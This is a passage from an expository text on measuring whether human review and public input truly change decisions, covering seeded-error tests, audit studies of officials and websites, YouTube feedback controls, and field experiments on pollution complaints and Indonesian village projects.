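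An official's catch rate on seeded errors and her override rate on real cases should reveal more together than either does alone. Suppose an official at the benefits agency catches 80% of seeded errors, and experts have established that the software is wrong in 200 of 10,000 real claims. If she is equally good at catching real errors, she should correct about 160 of them. If she has overridden only 30 of the 10,000 recommendations, she has caught at most 15% of the real errors. She does much better on the tests, perhaps because she recognises them or because the software's own mistakes are harder to see.

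Ghanem goes further and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate isn't reviewing at all. This claim is too strong when errors are rare. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer has seen 500, there is a 61% chance that she has never seen an error. If the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, she should have seen about ten errors, and a record of no overrides would be strong evidence that she isn't reviewing.

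He also recommends testing reviewers on seeded faults without the machine's help. If an official finds 90% of the errors alone but only 60% with a recommendation on the screen, she has the necessary skill and the recommendation is making her miss errors. The agency might then ask her to write down her own judgment before it shows her the machine's. Ghanem predicts that this order would keep reviewers' mistakes more independent of the machine's, and the agency could test that prediction with seeded cases.

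### How seeding changes the work

Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the *target prevalence effect*. Buser and colleagues trace it to laboratory experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and others, in which people searching images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Threat image projection works against this effect. At the airport in their study, an inserted image appeared in about one bag in 34, so screeners had a reason to keep looking.

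The same would happen in an office. If the software makes one wrong recommendation in every 1,000 claims, an official who handles 200 claims a day sees about one error a week. If the agency seeds another 3% of claims with errors, she will see about 31 a week. She may well become more alert, which would benefit real claimants if it also makes her more likely to notice the real error.

This makes the result harder to interpret, because the catch rate is measured while errors are common. If the agency runs the test for three months, reports that officials catch 80% of errors and then stops, officials will go back to seeing one error a week and may catch a far smaller share. The agency would have to continue the seeding to keep both the benefit and the accuracy of the figure. It could also measure the effect by randomly assigning teams to different seeding rates, say 0.5% and 3%, and comparing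 the share of seeded errors they catch. A large difference would suggest that officials miss more errors without seeded cases than they did in the test.

Knowing that tests occur may matter as much as encountering one. Screeners in the airport study knew that the system was monitoring them, and the possibility of a test gives people a reason to treat every case carefully. Hundl and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing could reduce laboratory errors by as much as 46%, depending on how biased the examiners are and what penalties they face. That figure doesn't come from Houston's own results.

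Seeding can also make people less careful. If nearly every weapon a screener sees is fictional, she may assume a bag is harmless once the system tells her it contained no inserted image. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests with real objects as well. Similarly, an official might come to assume any glaring error is a test. She would still object to it, but she might not warn colleagues that the software has started making a new kind of mistake.

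### After the reviewer objects

A seeded case normally ends with the reviewer's decision. When a screener catches a fictional gun, the image disappears, and nobody has to search the bag or call the police. The catch rate therefore can't show whether her colleagues would have found a real gun after she raised the alarm. A covert test goes further, because the airport counts a success only if its staff find the object. It can also test hand and body searches, which inserted images don't involve.

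The precautions that make a seeded case harmless often prevent it from testing the execution step. In Houston, staff keep DNA profiles from blind cases out of the national database because an invented crime should not lead police to a real person. The programme therefore tests how well analysts extract and interpret DNA, but not whether a correct profile would lead to the right match.

Testers at the benefits agency could more safely follow a corrected refusal through to payment, because they can send the money to a bank account they control and then return it. A prison could not release someone to test whether staff follow a reviewer's order, so its testers would have to stop at the last step they can undo, such as the release paperwork.

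### Errors that nobody thought to seed

Testers can insert only the errors they have thought of. In the airport's libraries, 60% or more of the images showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other familiar items. The covert tests used the same categories, so the agreement between the two is weak evidence of how screeners would handle a weapon of an unfamiliar design.

Averages can hide weaknesses even among familiar items. In the covert tests, the odds of finding a knife were only about half the odds of finding a gun. A screener who was good at finding bombs but poor at finding knives could still have a respectable overall score, because the libraries contained far more bombs. Testers should therefore report results for each kind of error and insert enough test cases of each kind to support a conclusion.

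Errors that a machine makes by itself may be systematically harder to catch than planted ones. Ghanem defines a ratio that measures this:

*ρ* = share of the machine's own errors that the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently seeded errors that she misses

If an official misses 50% of the software's own errors and 20% of the seeded ones, *ρ*, the ratio of the two miss rates, is 2.5, and her 80% catch rate on the seeded errors greatly overstates how well she protects claimants. A value of 1 would mean that she misses both kinds at the same rate, so the tests are a fair guide to how well she catches the software's own errors. Values above 1 are likely when she is prone to the same mistakes as the software, for instance because both rely on the same incorrect record or because she read the software's explanation before forming her own view.

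To estimate the ratio, the agency would again need independent experts to recheck a random sample of accepted recommendations. It could then model new seeded cases on the errors the experts find. Ghanem advises organisations to keep their test sets secret and change them regularly, since anyone who learns what is in them can prepare for only those errors. Even a well-maintained set will lag behind the software, because every update can introduce kinds of mistakes that neither the testers nor the experts have seen.

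## Audit studies of officials, websites and platforms

Testers need an institution's cooperation to hide seeded cases in its work, but outsiders can pose as constituents or customers without it. In an *audit study*, researchers send matched requests to many institutions, vary one feature at random and compare the responses. Most audits of public officials have tested whether they answer letters. Audits of websites and platforms can also test the execution step, because the researchers make a choice themselves, such as refusing to be tracked, and check whether the company complies.

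### A matched pair of letters

For *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, Butler and Broockman (2011) sent a short email to thousands of US state legislators in October 2008, a month before the presidential election. The sender, an invented man, asked whom he should call to register to vote and whether he had to do anything special to vote in future primaries. About half of the emails were signed Jake Mueller and half DeShawn Jackson, names the researchers chose because almost every American called Jake is white and almost every American called DeShawn is black.

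Jake and DeShawn had no history with any legislator, and they sent the same text apart from the name. A lottery decided which name each office saw, so any difference in replies beyond chance must come from the name. Comparing the replies that real black and white constituents receive could not have shown what caused a difference, because the two groups might ask for different things, live in different districts or have met their legislator before.

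The experiment compares groups of offices, because each office received only one email. An office that ignored DeShawn might have ignored Jake too, so the experiment can't show that any particular legislator discriminated. Butler and Broockman kept the legislators' responses anonymous partly for this reason.

The design comes from research on hiring. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls from employers than similar ones with black-sounding names.

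Unlike a planted error, these audits test whether an official's decision stays the same when it should, because only the applicant's name is different.

### Who gets an answer

Butler and Broockman reached 4,859 legislators by email, and 56.5% of them replied. When the email did not indicate the sender's party, 60.5% replied if the sender was named Jake and 55.3% if he was named DeShawn. If the name made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

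Legislators might have ignored DeShawn because they assumed he was a Democrat. To test this, the researchers asked about Democratic or Republican primaries in two thirds of the emails. The gap between the names disappeared overall in these emails, but Republicans still answered DeShawn 4.8 percentage points less often, while Democrats answered him 3.7 points more often. Neither party's difference was statistically significant.

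The legislators' own race seemed to matter more than their party. When the email gave no hint of the sender's party, white Democrats answered DeShawn 6.8 percentage points less often than Jake, and white Republicans 7.6 points less often. Democrats from minority groups answered DeShawn 16.5 points more often. But the lottery assigned the names, not the legislators' race, so other differences between the legislators or their districts may explain the pattern.

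The evidence for an overall bias is weaker than the 5-point gap suggests. Across all 4,859 emails, legislators replied to about 57.4% of those from Jake and 55.6% of those from DeShawn, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This pooled result deserves some weight in judging whether legislators in general neglect black constituents, even though the emails without a party hint are closer to what people usually write.

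Officials who don't face competitive elections also answer letters, and an audit can help to show why. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, posted a plea for help on the official web forums of 2,103 Chinese counties. The writer said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, that his mother was ill and his son in school, and that a local committee had refused them *Dibao*, a cash benefit for poor households. Some posts contained one of three additions, which the researchers assigned at random:

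| Addition to the post | Counties | Effect on the reply rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 519 | (32% replied) |
| Others here are in the same position, and we may act together | 525 | +10 points |
| I will have to report this to higher officials | 531 | +8 points |
| I am a long-standing, loyal Communist Party member | 528 | +4 points (could be chance) |

The threat of joint action also raised the share of counties that replied publicly, from 21% to more than 31%. The other two additions had smaller effects on public replies, and in the simplest comparison these could be due to chance. County officials therefore seem to respond both to pressure from citizens and to fear of trouble with their superiors. Counting forum posts could not have shown this, because people who make threats may also have more serious problems.

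Individual audit experiments on officials often disagree. *How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa, 2017) combined 41 of them, 33 from the United States. Officials answered 53% of messages on average, but the rate ranged from 19% to 79%. Senders from racial or ethnic minorities were 9.4 percentage points less likely to get an answer, or 4.6 points less likely after adjusting for fixed differences between the studies. The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because researchers who use minority names may also write to busier officials or ask for different things.

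The average does not hold in every experiment. In one, US housing officials were 3.2 percentage points more likely to answer black senders than white ones. Costa also found that elected officials answered 18 percentage points less often than unelected ones. Elected officials may answer less often because they get more mail, but officials were not randomly assigned to elected posts, so other differences between the two groups could explain the gap.

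### A reply is not an action

All of these experiments measure whether somebody wrote back. In the Chinese experiment, a county could count as responsive by telling the writer which office to visit. For practical and ethical reasons, Chen and colleagues asked only for information. The posts did not come from real families, so the researchers could not check whether the threats would have got anyone the benefit.

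Suppose one benefits agency answers every complaint within two days but never changes a decision. Another never replies but corrects the payment in 30% of the cases people complain about. An audit that measures reply rates would score the first agency at 100% and the second at zero, although only the second changes any decisions in response to complaints.

Replies can be useful if the sender needs information. But the Butler and Broockman emails asked an easy question, and the median reply was only about 49 words long. A staff member may have written the replies without the legislator's knowledge. Costa reports that 19 of the 41 experiments also measured reply quality, and in those, officials gave a "good" answer to about 45% of messages. That is a better measure than the reply rate, but it still doesn't show whether the official did anything for the sender.

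A reply can also be a formality. Costa left out an experiment in Sweden because national law requires officials there to answer every request, and almost all of them did. The replies show that officials obeyed the law, which is valuable, but they don't show that letters affect officials' decisions.

With software, such formalities take less work. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments in which Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch showed people replies from a legislator's office written by a person, by AI under human supervision or by AI alone. According to the GovLab's summary, AI can increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal. If so, an office could raise both its reply rate and its constituents' trust without anyone reading the letters. To learn whether a letter changes anything else, researchers have to measure what happens after the reply, as some have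 done by testing whether citizens' appeals affect pollution levels.

### When a machine writes the letter

Legislators also treat letters as a sign of what the public wants. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University describe an audit that tested how well letters serve this purpose when software can write them. In 2020 they asked students to write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues. They gave these to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, and had it write more letters of the same kind. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by the students and some by the model.

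Legislators answered the machine's letters only 2 percentage points less often than the students'. The rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. On education, legislators answered the machine's letters slightly more often, though the difference could be due to chance. On policing, taxes and reproductive rights, they answered its letters only about 4 points less often.

Kreps and Kriner take this as evidence that legislators found the machine-written letters almost as credible as the human-written ones. That is plausible, but a reply rate is an indirect measure of belief. An office that sends everybody the same acknowledgement would answer both kinds equally often even if it could tell them apart. The students' letters also came from invented constituents, so the experiment didn't test whether legislators can tell either kind from a real voter's letter.

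GPT-3, an early model, made mistakes that a careful reader could catch. One letter named its writer as Rebecca Johnson but later described her as a single father. Another, written as if by a hunter, was inconsistent about which side of the gun debate it supported. Current models rarely make such errors, so legislators would probably find their letters even harder to recognise.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from complaints about real campaigns, which show that the problem now occurs outside experiments but can't measure its effect. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign* (March 2026) gave more details of the Speak4 campaign on the Bay Area's air rules, including a critic's statement that people were finding emails in their names that they had never written or authorised. Finney (2025) of Idaho Reports described emails that some Idaho lawmakers believed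 were fake. One recipient recognised several of the names but saw that the addresses were wrong, and the supposed senders he asked said they had sent nothing. It isn't clear whether AI wrote the Idaho emails, and an organisation that campaigned for the tax cut they supported objected that politicians were dismissing its supporters as spam.

A letter sent in a resident's name without her permission is a fraud even if a person wrote every word. A separate problem arises when a resident asks AI to put her own opinion into a letter. The opinion is still hers, but the letter no longer shows that she cared enough to spend an hour on it. Brookings is mainly concerned with this second problem. Legislators used to be able to infer from a pile of individual letters that many people felt strongly, because each letter took effort.

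Detection software would help only a little. Kreps and Kriner cite accuracy rates of close to 90% for software that identifies machine-written text. Suppose an office receives 1,000 letters, 100 of them written by AI, and the software correctly classifies 90% of each kind. It would correctly flag 90 letters written by AI and wrongly flag 90 written by people, so half of the flagged letters would be from people.

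Legislators could check authorship more directly by contacting a random sample of the supposed senders. If they reached 50 people and 10 denied having sent the letter, the true share of fraudulent letters would probably be between about 11% and 33%. They could learn what the wider public thinks from polls, as Kreps and Kriner suggest, because the organizers of a mail campaign don't choose whom a pollster asks.

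In the blog post *Arguing with the Machine*, McCabe argues that conscientious representatives are the most vulnerable because they will feel obliged to answer serious-looking arguments that take almost no effort to produce, so answering more letters is not a solution. If a flood of such letters lowers an office's reply rate, an audit might record the office as less responsive to citizens when it is only receiving more mail.

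### Refusing cookies and looking at what the site stores

Auditors of a website can make the human decision themselves and vary it. They can open the site in a clean browser, refuse tracking and see what the site stores, then clear the browser, accept tracking and look again. Such audits are the most direct test of the execution step because an auditor can appear to the site as the same new visitor twice in five minutes. If the site does the same thing after a refusal as after an acceptance, the visitor's choice had no influence.

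*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) checked European websites that used an advertising industry standard for recording consent. The standard has cookie banners turn a visitor's choice into a code that advertising companies can read. Of 1,426 sites, 141 recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. The researchers tested 560 sites more thoroughly and found that 27 (about 5%) recorded consent after the visitor had refused.

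On those 27 sites, the stored codes were false, so an inspector who relied on them would have concluded that these visitors had agreed to tracking. The other sites may not have obeyed the refusal either, because a site or an advertiser can ignore a correct code.

A later audit examined what sites did after a refusal rather than what they recorded. For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula and colleagues (2024) built software that selected the refusal option on cookie notices and examined the cookies that followed, then ran it on about 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of the sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably collected visitors' data even after a refusal.

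The two studies differ mainly in what they measured, so the rise from 5% to 65% doesn't mean that websites became worse. A site can record a refusal correctly and still place an advertising cookie, which the first test would miss and the second would catch. Auditors should therefore observe the last step they can reach. The samples also differed, and the later study used software to judge which cookies needed consent, so some of its cases may be mistakes.

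Later in 2020, the industry replaced the version of the standard that Matte and colleagues had tested, so their figures no longer describe current banners. Regulators have since imposed large fines for the same kind of failure. In September 2025, France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined the fashion retailer Shein €150 million. It found, among other things, that the site placed new cookies after visitors clicked "refuse all" and kept reading cookies it had placed earlier. Shein said it would appeal.

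### California's action against Healthline

Healthline publishes medical articles online, so a list of what someone has read there can reveal a lot about them. California law gives people the right to stop companies from selling their data or sharing it for targeted advertising. In July 2025 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, then the largest under the state's consumer privacy law.

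The state alleged that Healthline kept sharing data with advertising companies after readers had opted out, and that its cookie banner failed to turn off the tracking it appeared to control. The data included article titles that implied a reader had a particular illness, such as one addressed to people newly diagnosed with HIV.

Readers could fill in a form or change a setting to opt out, and the page would look as if the opt-out had worked. But they can't normally see what a page sends to other companies, so thousands of them could use a broken control without anyone complaining. To find out whether a control works, someone has to opt out and then inspect the traffic.

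The settlement required Healthline to ensure its opt-outs work, which is more useful than requiring another policy document. California has since brought similar cases, including one that Disney settled for $2.75 million in February 2026. The state alleged that opt-outs on Disney's streaming services did not apply to all of a customer's devices and services. These cases can't show how common the failure is, because the state chooses which companies to investigate.

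Since January 2026, California's rules have also required websites to show visitors whether the site has processed their browser's opt-out signal. This will help people notice when a site has ignored the signal altogether. But the confirmation is another formal record, and a badly configured site could display it while still sending data to advertisers, so the state will still need to check what data sites send.

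### YouTube's feedback buttons

A cookie refusal has a fairly clear meaning, so an auditor can usually tell whether a site has complied. Compliance is harder to judge for buttons that let people influence an algorithm. YouTube viewers can dislike a video, remove it from their watch history, mark a recommendation "Not interested" or click "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested these four controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022).

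The researchers, Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky, recruited 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. They randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. In four groups, the button sent YouTube one of the four kinds of feedback, and in a control group it sent nothing. Volunteers saw the same button in every group, so the comparison isolated the effect of the feedback YouTube received.

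The researchers then looked for later recommendations that resembled a video the volunteer had rejected. They trained software to judge this, using pairs of videos that people had compared. If the control group received 100 such recommendations and another group of the same size received 57, the feedback had prevented 43%. The results were:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
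|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

All four controls had some effect, but even the best left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. One worked about four times as well as another, but a log of clicks would show only that viewers had used each one.

YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to block whole topics or viewpoints, since this could trap people in echo chambers. The objection has some merit, because "Don't recommend channel" applies to only one channel and can work perfectly while YouTube recommends a similar video from another. Mozilla measured whether viewers got what they probably wanted, which is a stricter test than whether YouTube carried out the literal instruction. Both are worth measuring, because a control can do what its label says and still give people little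 power over what they see.

A later experiment ranked the controls very differently. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single kind of feedback to try to remove that topic from their recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the homepage recommendations on the topic. None of the controls had much effect on the recommendations shown next to a video.

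YouTube may have improved the button in the meantime, but the experiments also measured different things. The automated accounts clicked it repeatedly and simulated no other interests, while Mozilla's volunteers used it when they wanted to and otherwise watched as usual. The 88% is closer to what a determined viewer could achieve on the homepage, and the 11% to what ordinary use achieved in 2021 and 2022. Many people don't use the button at all. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44% hadn't known it existed.

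Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one form of recommendation that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This lets users opt out of personalized recommendations, but it doesn't set a minimum effect for feedback buttons, so a platform could comply and still offer a "Not interested" button that does very little.

### What audits cost

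Audits of officials usually depend on deception. Butler and Broockman argued that only invented senders could answer their question, because researchers can't randomly assign a race to real people. They chose an easy request to save the legislators time. Chen and colleagues also invented identity and telephone numbers for forums that required them. They didn't tell the officials about the experiment afterwards, partly because a notice would take up more of the officials' time and partly because it might make them distrust real applicants for the benefit.

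Keeping quiet protects those applicants, but it also prevents officials from objecting to their part in the research, as some do when they find out. In *There Probably Needs to Be a Law*, a column prompted by a member of West Virginia's legislature, Erickson complained about the Cornell experiment and its pretend constituents. He wrongly stated that AI had generated all of the letters, but his complaint about the deception would apply equally to the letters students wrote.

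Audit studies can take up a lot of officials' time even when each request is small. If legislators' offices spent an average of three minutes on each of the 32,398 Cornell emails, they spent about 1,620 hours in total, or 40 weeks of full-time work for one person. Some of that work would have made real constituents wait a little longer. Researchers can take up less time by sending only as many letters as they need, and could avoid much of the deception by recruiting real constituents to send a letter they agree with. They could still randomise the wording or the timing, though not the sender's race.

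Tests of websites are much easier to defend. An automated visit takes no official's time, and the auditor's refusal of cookies is a genuine refusal. Mozilla's volunteers had agreed to take part. Regulators have little reason not to run such tests routinely, and the results are closer to the outcome people care about than replies to letters are.

Institutions may eventually learn to recognise auditors. If thousands of legislators received the same question about voter registration on one weekend, any two who compared their mail could become suspicious. Recognition would tend to make an audit understate discrimination. If the true gap between two names were 5 points, but half of the offices spotted the test and treated both names alike, the audit would find a gap of only 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk by making neighbouring counties less likely to receive the same version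 of their post. None of these audits of officials measured how often offices recognised the test, though researchers could estimate this by asking a sample of offices afterwards whether any recent letter had seemed fake.

Websites can recognise auditors more easily, because an automated browser often behaves differently from a person's. A company could honour refusals from visitors who look like test software and ignore everyone else's. To guard against this, auditors can use ordinary browsers on home internet connections, or ask volunteers to test the site from their own accounts, as Mozilla did.

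## Field experiments that follow citizens' input to the outcome

To learn whether complaints lead to more than replies, researchers have to randomly choose which problems people complain about, then measure whether those problems improve. This is expensive because somebody has to measure air pollution or the gravel in a road without relying on the officials responsible for it. The fullest example comes from China, where the government had already installed the measuring equipment.

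### Complaints about randomly chosen factories

China's largest industrial polluters must run sensors that report their emissions every hour, and regulators and the public can see the readings online. Even so, about a third of the monitored firms broke an emission limit in 2019. City regulators must inspect a plant before they can punish it, and they have reasons to be lenient. Some told researchers that local politicians want growth and jobs, but that protests over pollution can end an official's career.

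Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly assigned all 24,620 monitored firms to groups and ran an experiment from May to December 2020. Each day, software listed the firms that had exceeded a limit over the previous 24 hours. Graduate students who didn't know which group a firm was in removed false alarms, such as odd readings from a plant that had stopped production. Volunteers recruited through three environmental organisations then filed appeals according to the firm's group:

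| Group | Share of firms | Response to a violation | Firms in violation on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1/7 | None from the volunteers | 0.94% |
| Private appeal | 5/7 | A private message, web form or phone call to the regulator, a phone call to the firm, or calls to both | 0.71% |
| Public appeal | 1/7 | A post on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, that tagged the regulator | 0.36% |

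Private appeals cut violations by about a quarter and public appeals by 62%. Public appeals also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the firms' exhaust gases by 12.2% and a standard measure of organic pollution in their waste water by 3.7%, though the evidence for the drop in water pollution is weaker. Private appeals had smaller effects on both measures, and those effects could be due to chance.

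Regulators already had the pollution readings, so they learned from the appeals only that a citizen had noticed and objected. This makes the experiment an unusually clean test of whether public input matters, since a complaint normally also gives officials new information.

Large effects were possible partly because compliance was easy. When the researchers joined inspections, they saw that almost all large plants already owned the equipment they needed, but some switched it off at times to save energy. The fall in violations came almost entirely from firms that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the experiment. Complaints would probably achieve less where firms had to buy new equipment or regulators lacked the power to act.

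The public and private appeals used much the same wording, so the difference in their effects came largely from the channel. The private channels didn't differ detectably in effect from one another. Public posts also reached the firm, but calling both the regulator and the firm had no detectable advantage over calling one of them, so the posts probably worked at least partly because other people could see them.

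A complaints log would count private and public appeals equally, although public appeals prevented about two and a half times as many violations. An agency that moved complaints from a public page to a private form could therefore report the same number every year while citizens lost much of their influence.

### Ten likes from a marketing company

Buntaine and colleagues also tested whether a public appeal worked better if it looked popular. For a random half of the Weibo posts, they paid a company to add about ten likes and shares from accounts it operated. The other posts received fewer than one on average.

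Regulators replied to 15.5% of the ordinary posts and to about 6 percentage points more of the promoted ones. Replies to promoted posts were twice as long on average, counting no reply as zero words. The share of posts that led to a documented on-site investigation was nearly 65% higher for promoted posts, an increase of 4 or 5 percentage points. That implies a starting rate of about 7%, so most promoted posts still led to no documented investigation.

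These figures come from the regulators' own replies, and officials may have described their inspections more fully when they thought more people were watching. But the sensors provide some evidence that the extra effort was real, because firms were less likely to break a limit again if the post about their first violation had been promoted.

Regulators seem to have treated the likes as a warning of possible protest. In a summary of the experiment, Buntaine and colleagues (2022) write that the likes created "at least the appearance of growing public support". Regulators in the last three years of their five-year terms, who were closer to a possible promotion, responded more strongly to public appeals. In some private messages, the volunteers threatened to take the matter to higher officials, but this had no detectable effect. The same threat raised reply rates by 8 points in Chen and colleagues'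 experiment on county web forums. It may have added little here because higher officials can already see complaints made through the national environmental hotline and website.

These regulators responded strongly to signs of public opinion, which gave citizens real influence over them, but anyone willing to pay for ten likes could have the same influence. The experiment used it harmlessly, because the students had checked the violation in every post, but a company could use it to send inspectors to a competitor.

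### Whether the pollution moved elsewhere

Comparing firms with and without appeals can be misleading if the appeals affect both groups. Suppose a city's inspectors can make only a fixed number of visits each month, and appeals lead them to move five visits from firms without appeals to firms with them. If each visit prevents one violation, violations fall by five in one group and rise by five in the other. The comparison would show a gap of ten violations, although the city's total had not changed. Economists call this shift in violations *displacement*.

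To test whether appeals drew inspectors away from other firms, Buntaine and colleagues also randomised the share of firms that faced appeals in each city. They assigned 95% of firms to one of the appeal groups in 60% of cities, and 70% of firms in the rest. If appeals did divert inspectors, control firms should have polluted more in the 95% cities, where more firms faced appeals. The researchers found no detectable difference.

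Firms assigned to appeals had about 20% fewer violations in the 95% cities than in the 70% cities. Air-quality stations, which are separate from the factory sensors, also recorded about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide in the 95% cities. Both results are weak evidence, since each would pass only a lenient statistical test, but they suggest general deterrence rather than displacement. Under general deterrence, firms behave better because they see complaints all around them.

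This is stronger evidence against complete displacement than against partial displacement. If firms were spread evenly across cities, the 95% cities contained only about 700 control firms, too few to reveal a small increase in violations. The experiment also had no comparison cities without appeals. Inspectors may also have neglected duties that the factory sensors don't cover, such as handling complaints about bad smells from small workshops.

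Firms could also have reduced their recorded violations by tampering with the sensors. The ministry has outside teams install the equipment, and cameras monitor it, but the researchers still looked for signs of tampering. They counted days with more than four hours of missing data, and days when a plant was fully operating but its emissions were below a tenth of its yearly average. Neither was more common among firms with appeals.

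Skilled tampering might pass both checks, but a firm that falsely lowered its readings to avoid trouble would probably have reported emissions just under the limit. Firms in the public group mostly moved to below 40% of the limit, which is consistent with switching their equipment back on. The data from the air-quality stations are also evidence against tampering, because firms can't alter them.

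An auditor at the benefits agency would need similar checks. If he reversed some of the officials' decisions and payments changed to match, the payments team might have prioritised those files and left other claimants waiting. To test for this, he could randomise the share of files he reversed in each office and check whether payments on the untouched files were slower in offices with more reversals.

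Buntaine and colleagues estimate that filing an appeal takes under five minutes, and that public appeals against every violation could prevent 51,000 violations a year. The second estimate assumes that public posts would keep their effect after they became routine, but regulators might pay less attention if every violation produced an identical post. The volunteers filed only 2,941 appeals, while other citizens filed 5,478 about the same set of firms during the experiment. The results from the 95% cities suggest that appeals don't quickly lose their effect as their number grows, but these results cover a fairly narrow range.

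### Votes that raised satisfaction

The outcome changed a great deal in the Chinese experiment, but an experiment in Indonesia found a large change in how people felt about a decision and a much smaller one in the decision itself. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, studied 49 villages that were applying for grants from a national development programme. Each village proposed one general project, such as a road or an irrigation system, and one project chosen by women. A lottery assigned 32 villages to choose their projects at meetings, which about 48 people attended on average. In the other 17, all adults could vote on the general project and all women on the women's project. Turnout averaged 807 people, or 79% of those eligible, which was about 17 times the average attendance at the meetings.

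Villages that voted chose almost the same general projects as villages that held meetings. They picked a road or bridge 59% of the time, compared with 61% for villages that held meetings. But in the villages that voted, the share of people who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, and the share satisfied with the programme overall was 13 points higher.

At least two thirds of the effect on every measure of satisfaction remained after Olken adjusted for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's own part of the village, and whether it was the one the respondent had wanted most, so better projects don't explain most of the effect. Satisfaction with the general project rose among both men and women, but satisfaction with the women's project rose clearly only among women, the only people allowed to vote on it. People seem to have been more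 satisfied because they had taken part.

They also answered the survey before anyone had decided which proposals would receive money. The programme later funded 12 of the 49 general projects.

Turnout and satisfaction can rise while the decision stays the same, so neither is good evidence of influence. Judging by these measures, a ministry would have concluded that the votes gave villagers far more control over the choice of project. One village head had planned to use the meeting to steer money to Hamlet Five, whose support he needed in the next election. When he learned there would be a vote instead, he persuaded residents of Hamlet Four to vote for Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby for a road for them later. The ballot count would show a popular decision, although he got the result he had wanted from the start. Olken found no systematic evidence of such deals across the villages.

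The votes moved women's projects towards poorer hamlets, although the types of project moved closer to what village leaders preferred. General projects moved towards more central and less populous hamlets. These changes in location are important because villagers told Olken that location mattered more to them than the type of project. The votes couldn't change the options, because hamlet meetings drew up the list of projects under both methods.

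With so few villages, the near-identical shares of roads are also weak evidence that voting made no difference. The true gap could plausibly be about 30 points in either direction. Even if voting didn't change the type of project, villagers may still have had influence at the meetings. Before the choice, 64% of men named a road or bridge as the kind of project they wanted most, the same as the share of general projects that were roads or bridges. The meetings may already have been choosing what most men wanted, so a vote would have had little to change.

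Olken sees the higher satisfaction as a benefit in itself, because people may accept a decision more readily if they helped make it. That is reasonable, and villagers in places that voted were also more willing to promise unpaid labour. But an institution that wanted this acceptance without giving up any control could hold popular votes between options it had chosen in advance.

### Audits, invitations and missing gravel

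An earlier experiment in the same programme compared public participation with official inspection. Villages that built roads had to account for every rupiah, and received the next instalment only after an open village meeting had approved the accounts. This gave villagers formal control of the money, but usually only 30 to 50 people attended the meetings, most of them from the village elite.

To find out how much money was missing, Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, sent engineers to dig ten small holes in each finished road and measure the sand, rock and gravel. His team surveyed local prices and wages to estimate what the road had cost, then compared that estimate with the spending the village had reported. They built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost without theft. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was unaccounted for.

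Olken randomly varied two kinds of oversight across 608 villages. Some villages learned before construction began that government auditors would definitely inspect their project. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%. Separately, some villages received 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings that approved the accounts, and some of these also received anonymous comment forms.

In villages that expected an audit, 19.2% of the money for the main road was missing, compared with 27.7% in other villages. If audits had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. With smaller works such as culverts included, the gap was 9.1 points and the probability was about 3%. In one alternative analysis of the main roads, the reduction was only 4.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Olken's overall estimate of about eight points is reasonable but imprecise.

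The invitations increased participation in the meetings by about 40%, and the comment forms produced hundreds of comments in each village, but neither had a statistically significant effect on total missing spending. The invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three quarters of spending. Workers know whether they have been paid and have a strong reason to complain if they haven't, whereas thin gravel harms everyone a little, so each villager can hope that somebody else will check it. The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools handed them out, which stopped village leaders from passing them mainly to their supporters.

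This may help explain why complaints worked so much better in China. The Chinese volunteers had hourly readings that proved each violation, and most of them complained to an agency that could inspect the plant. The Indonesian villagers had to discover what was missing under a road and then confront their neighbours. More participation is unlikely to change much if people can't see the problem.

The audits worked mainly as a threat, since Olken's engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and the auditors seldom had proof of theft. They read their findings aloud at village meetings, which could embarrass officials and lose them votes. Olken estimates that only about 6% of the money was missing in audited villages where the head faced re-election within two years.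 Villagers' votes may therefore explain much of the audits' effect.

Some of the corruption may also have changed form. In villages that expected an audit, project officials' relatives got more of the jobs on the road, and the auditors didn't check hiring. Officials may have replaced stolen money with favours to their families, though they may also have hired relatives they trusted to do good work. A test that follows only one outcome can miss this kind of displacement.

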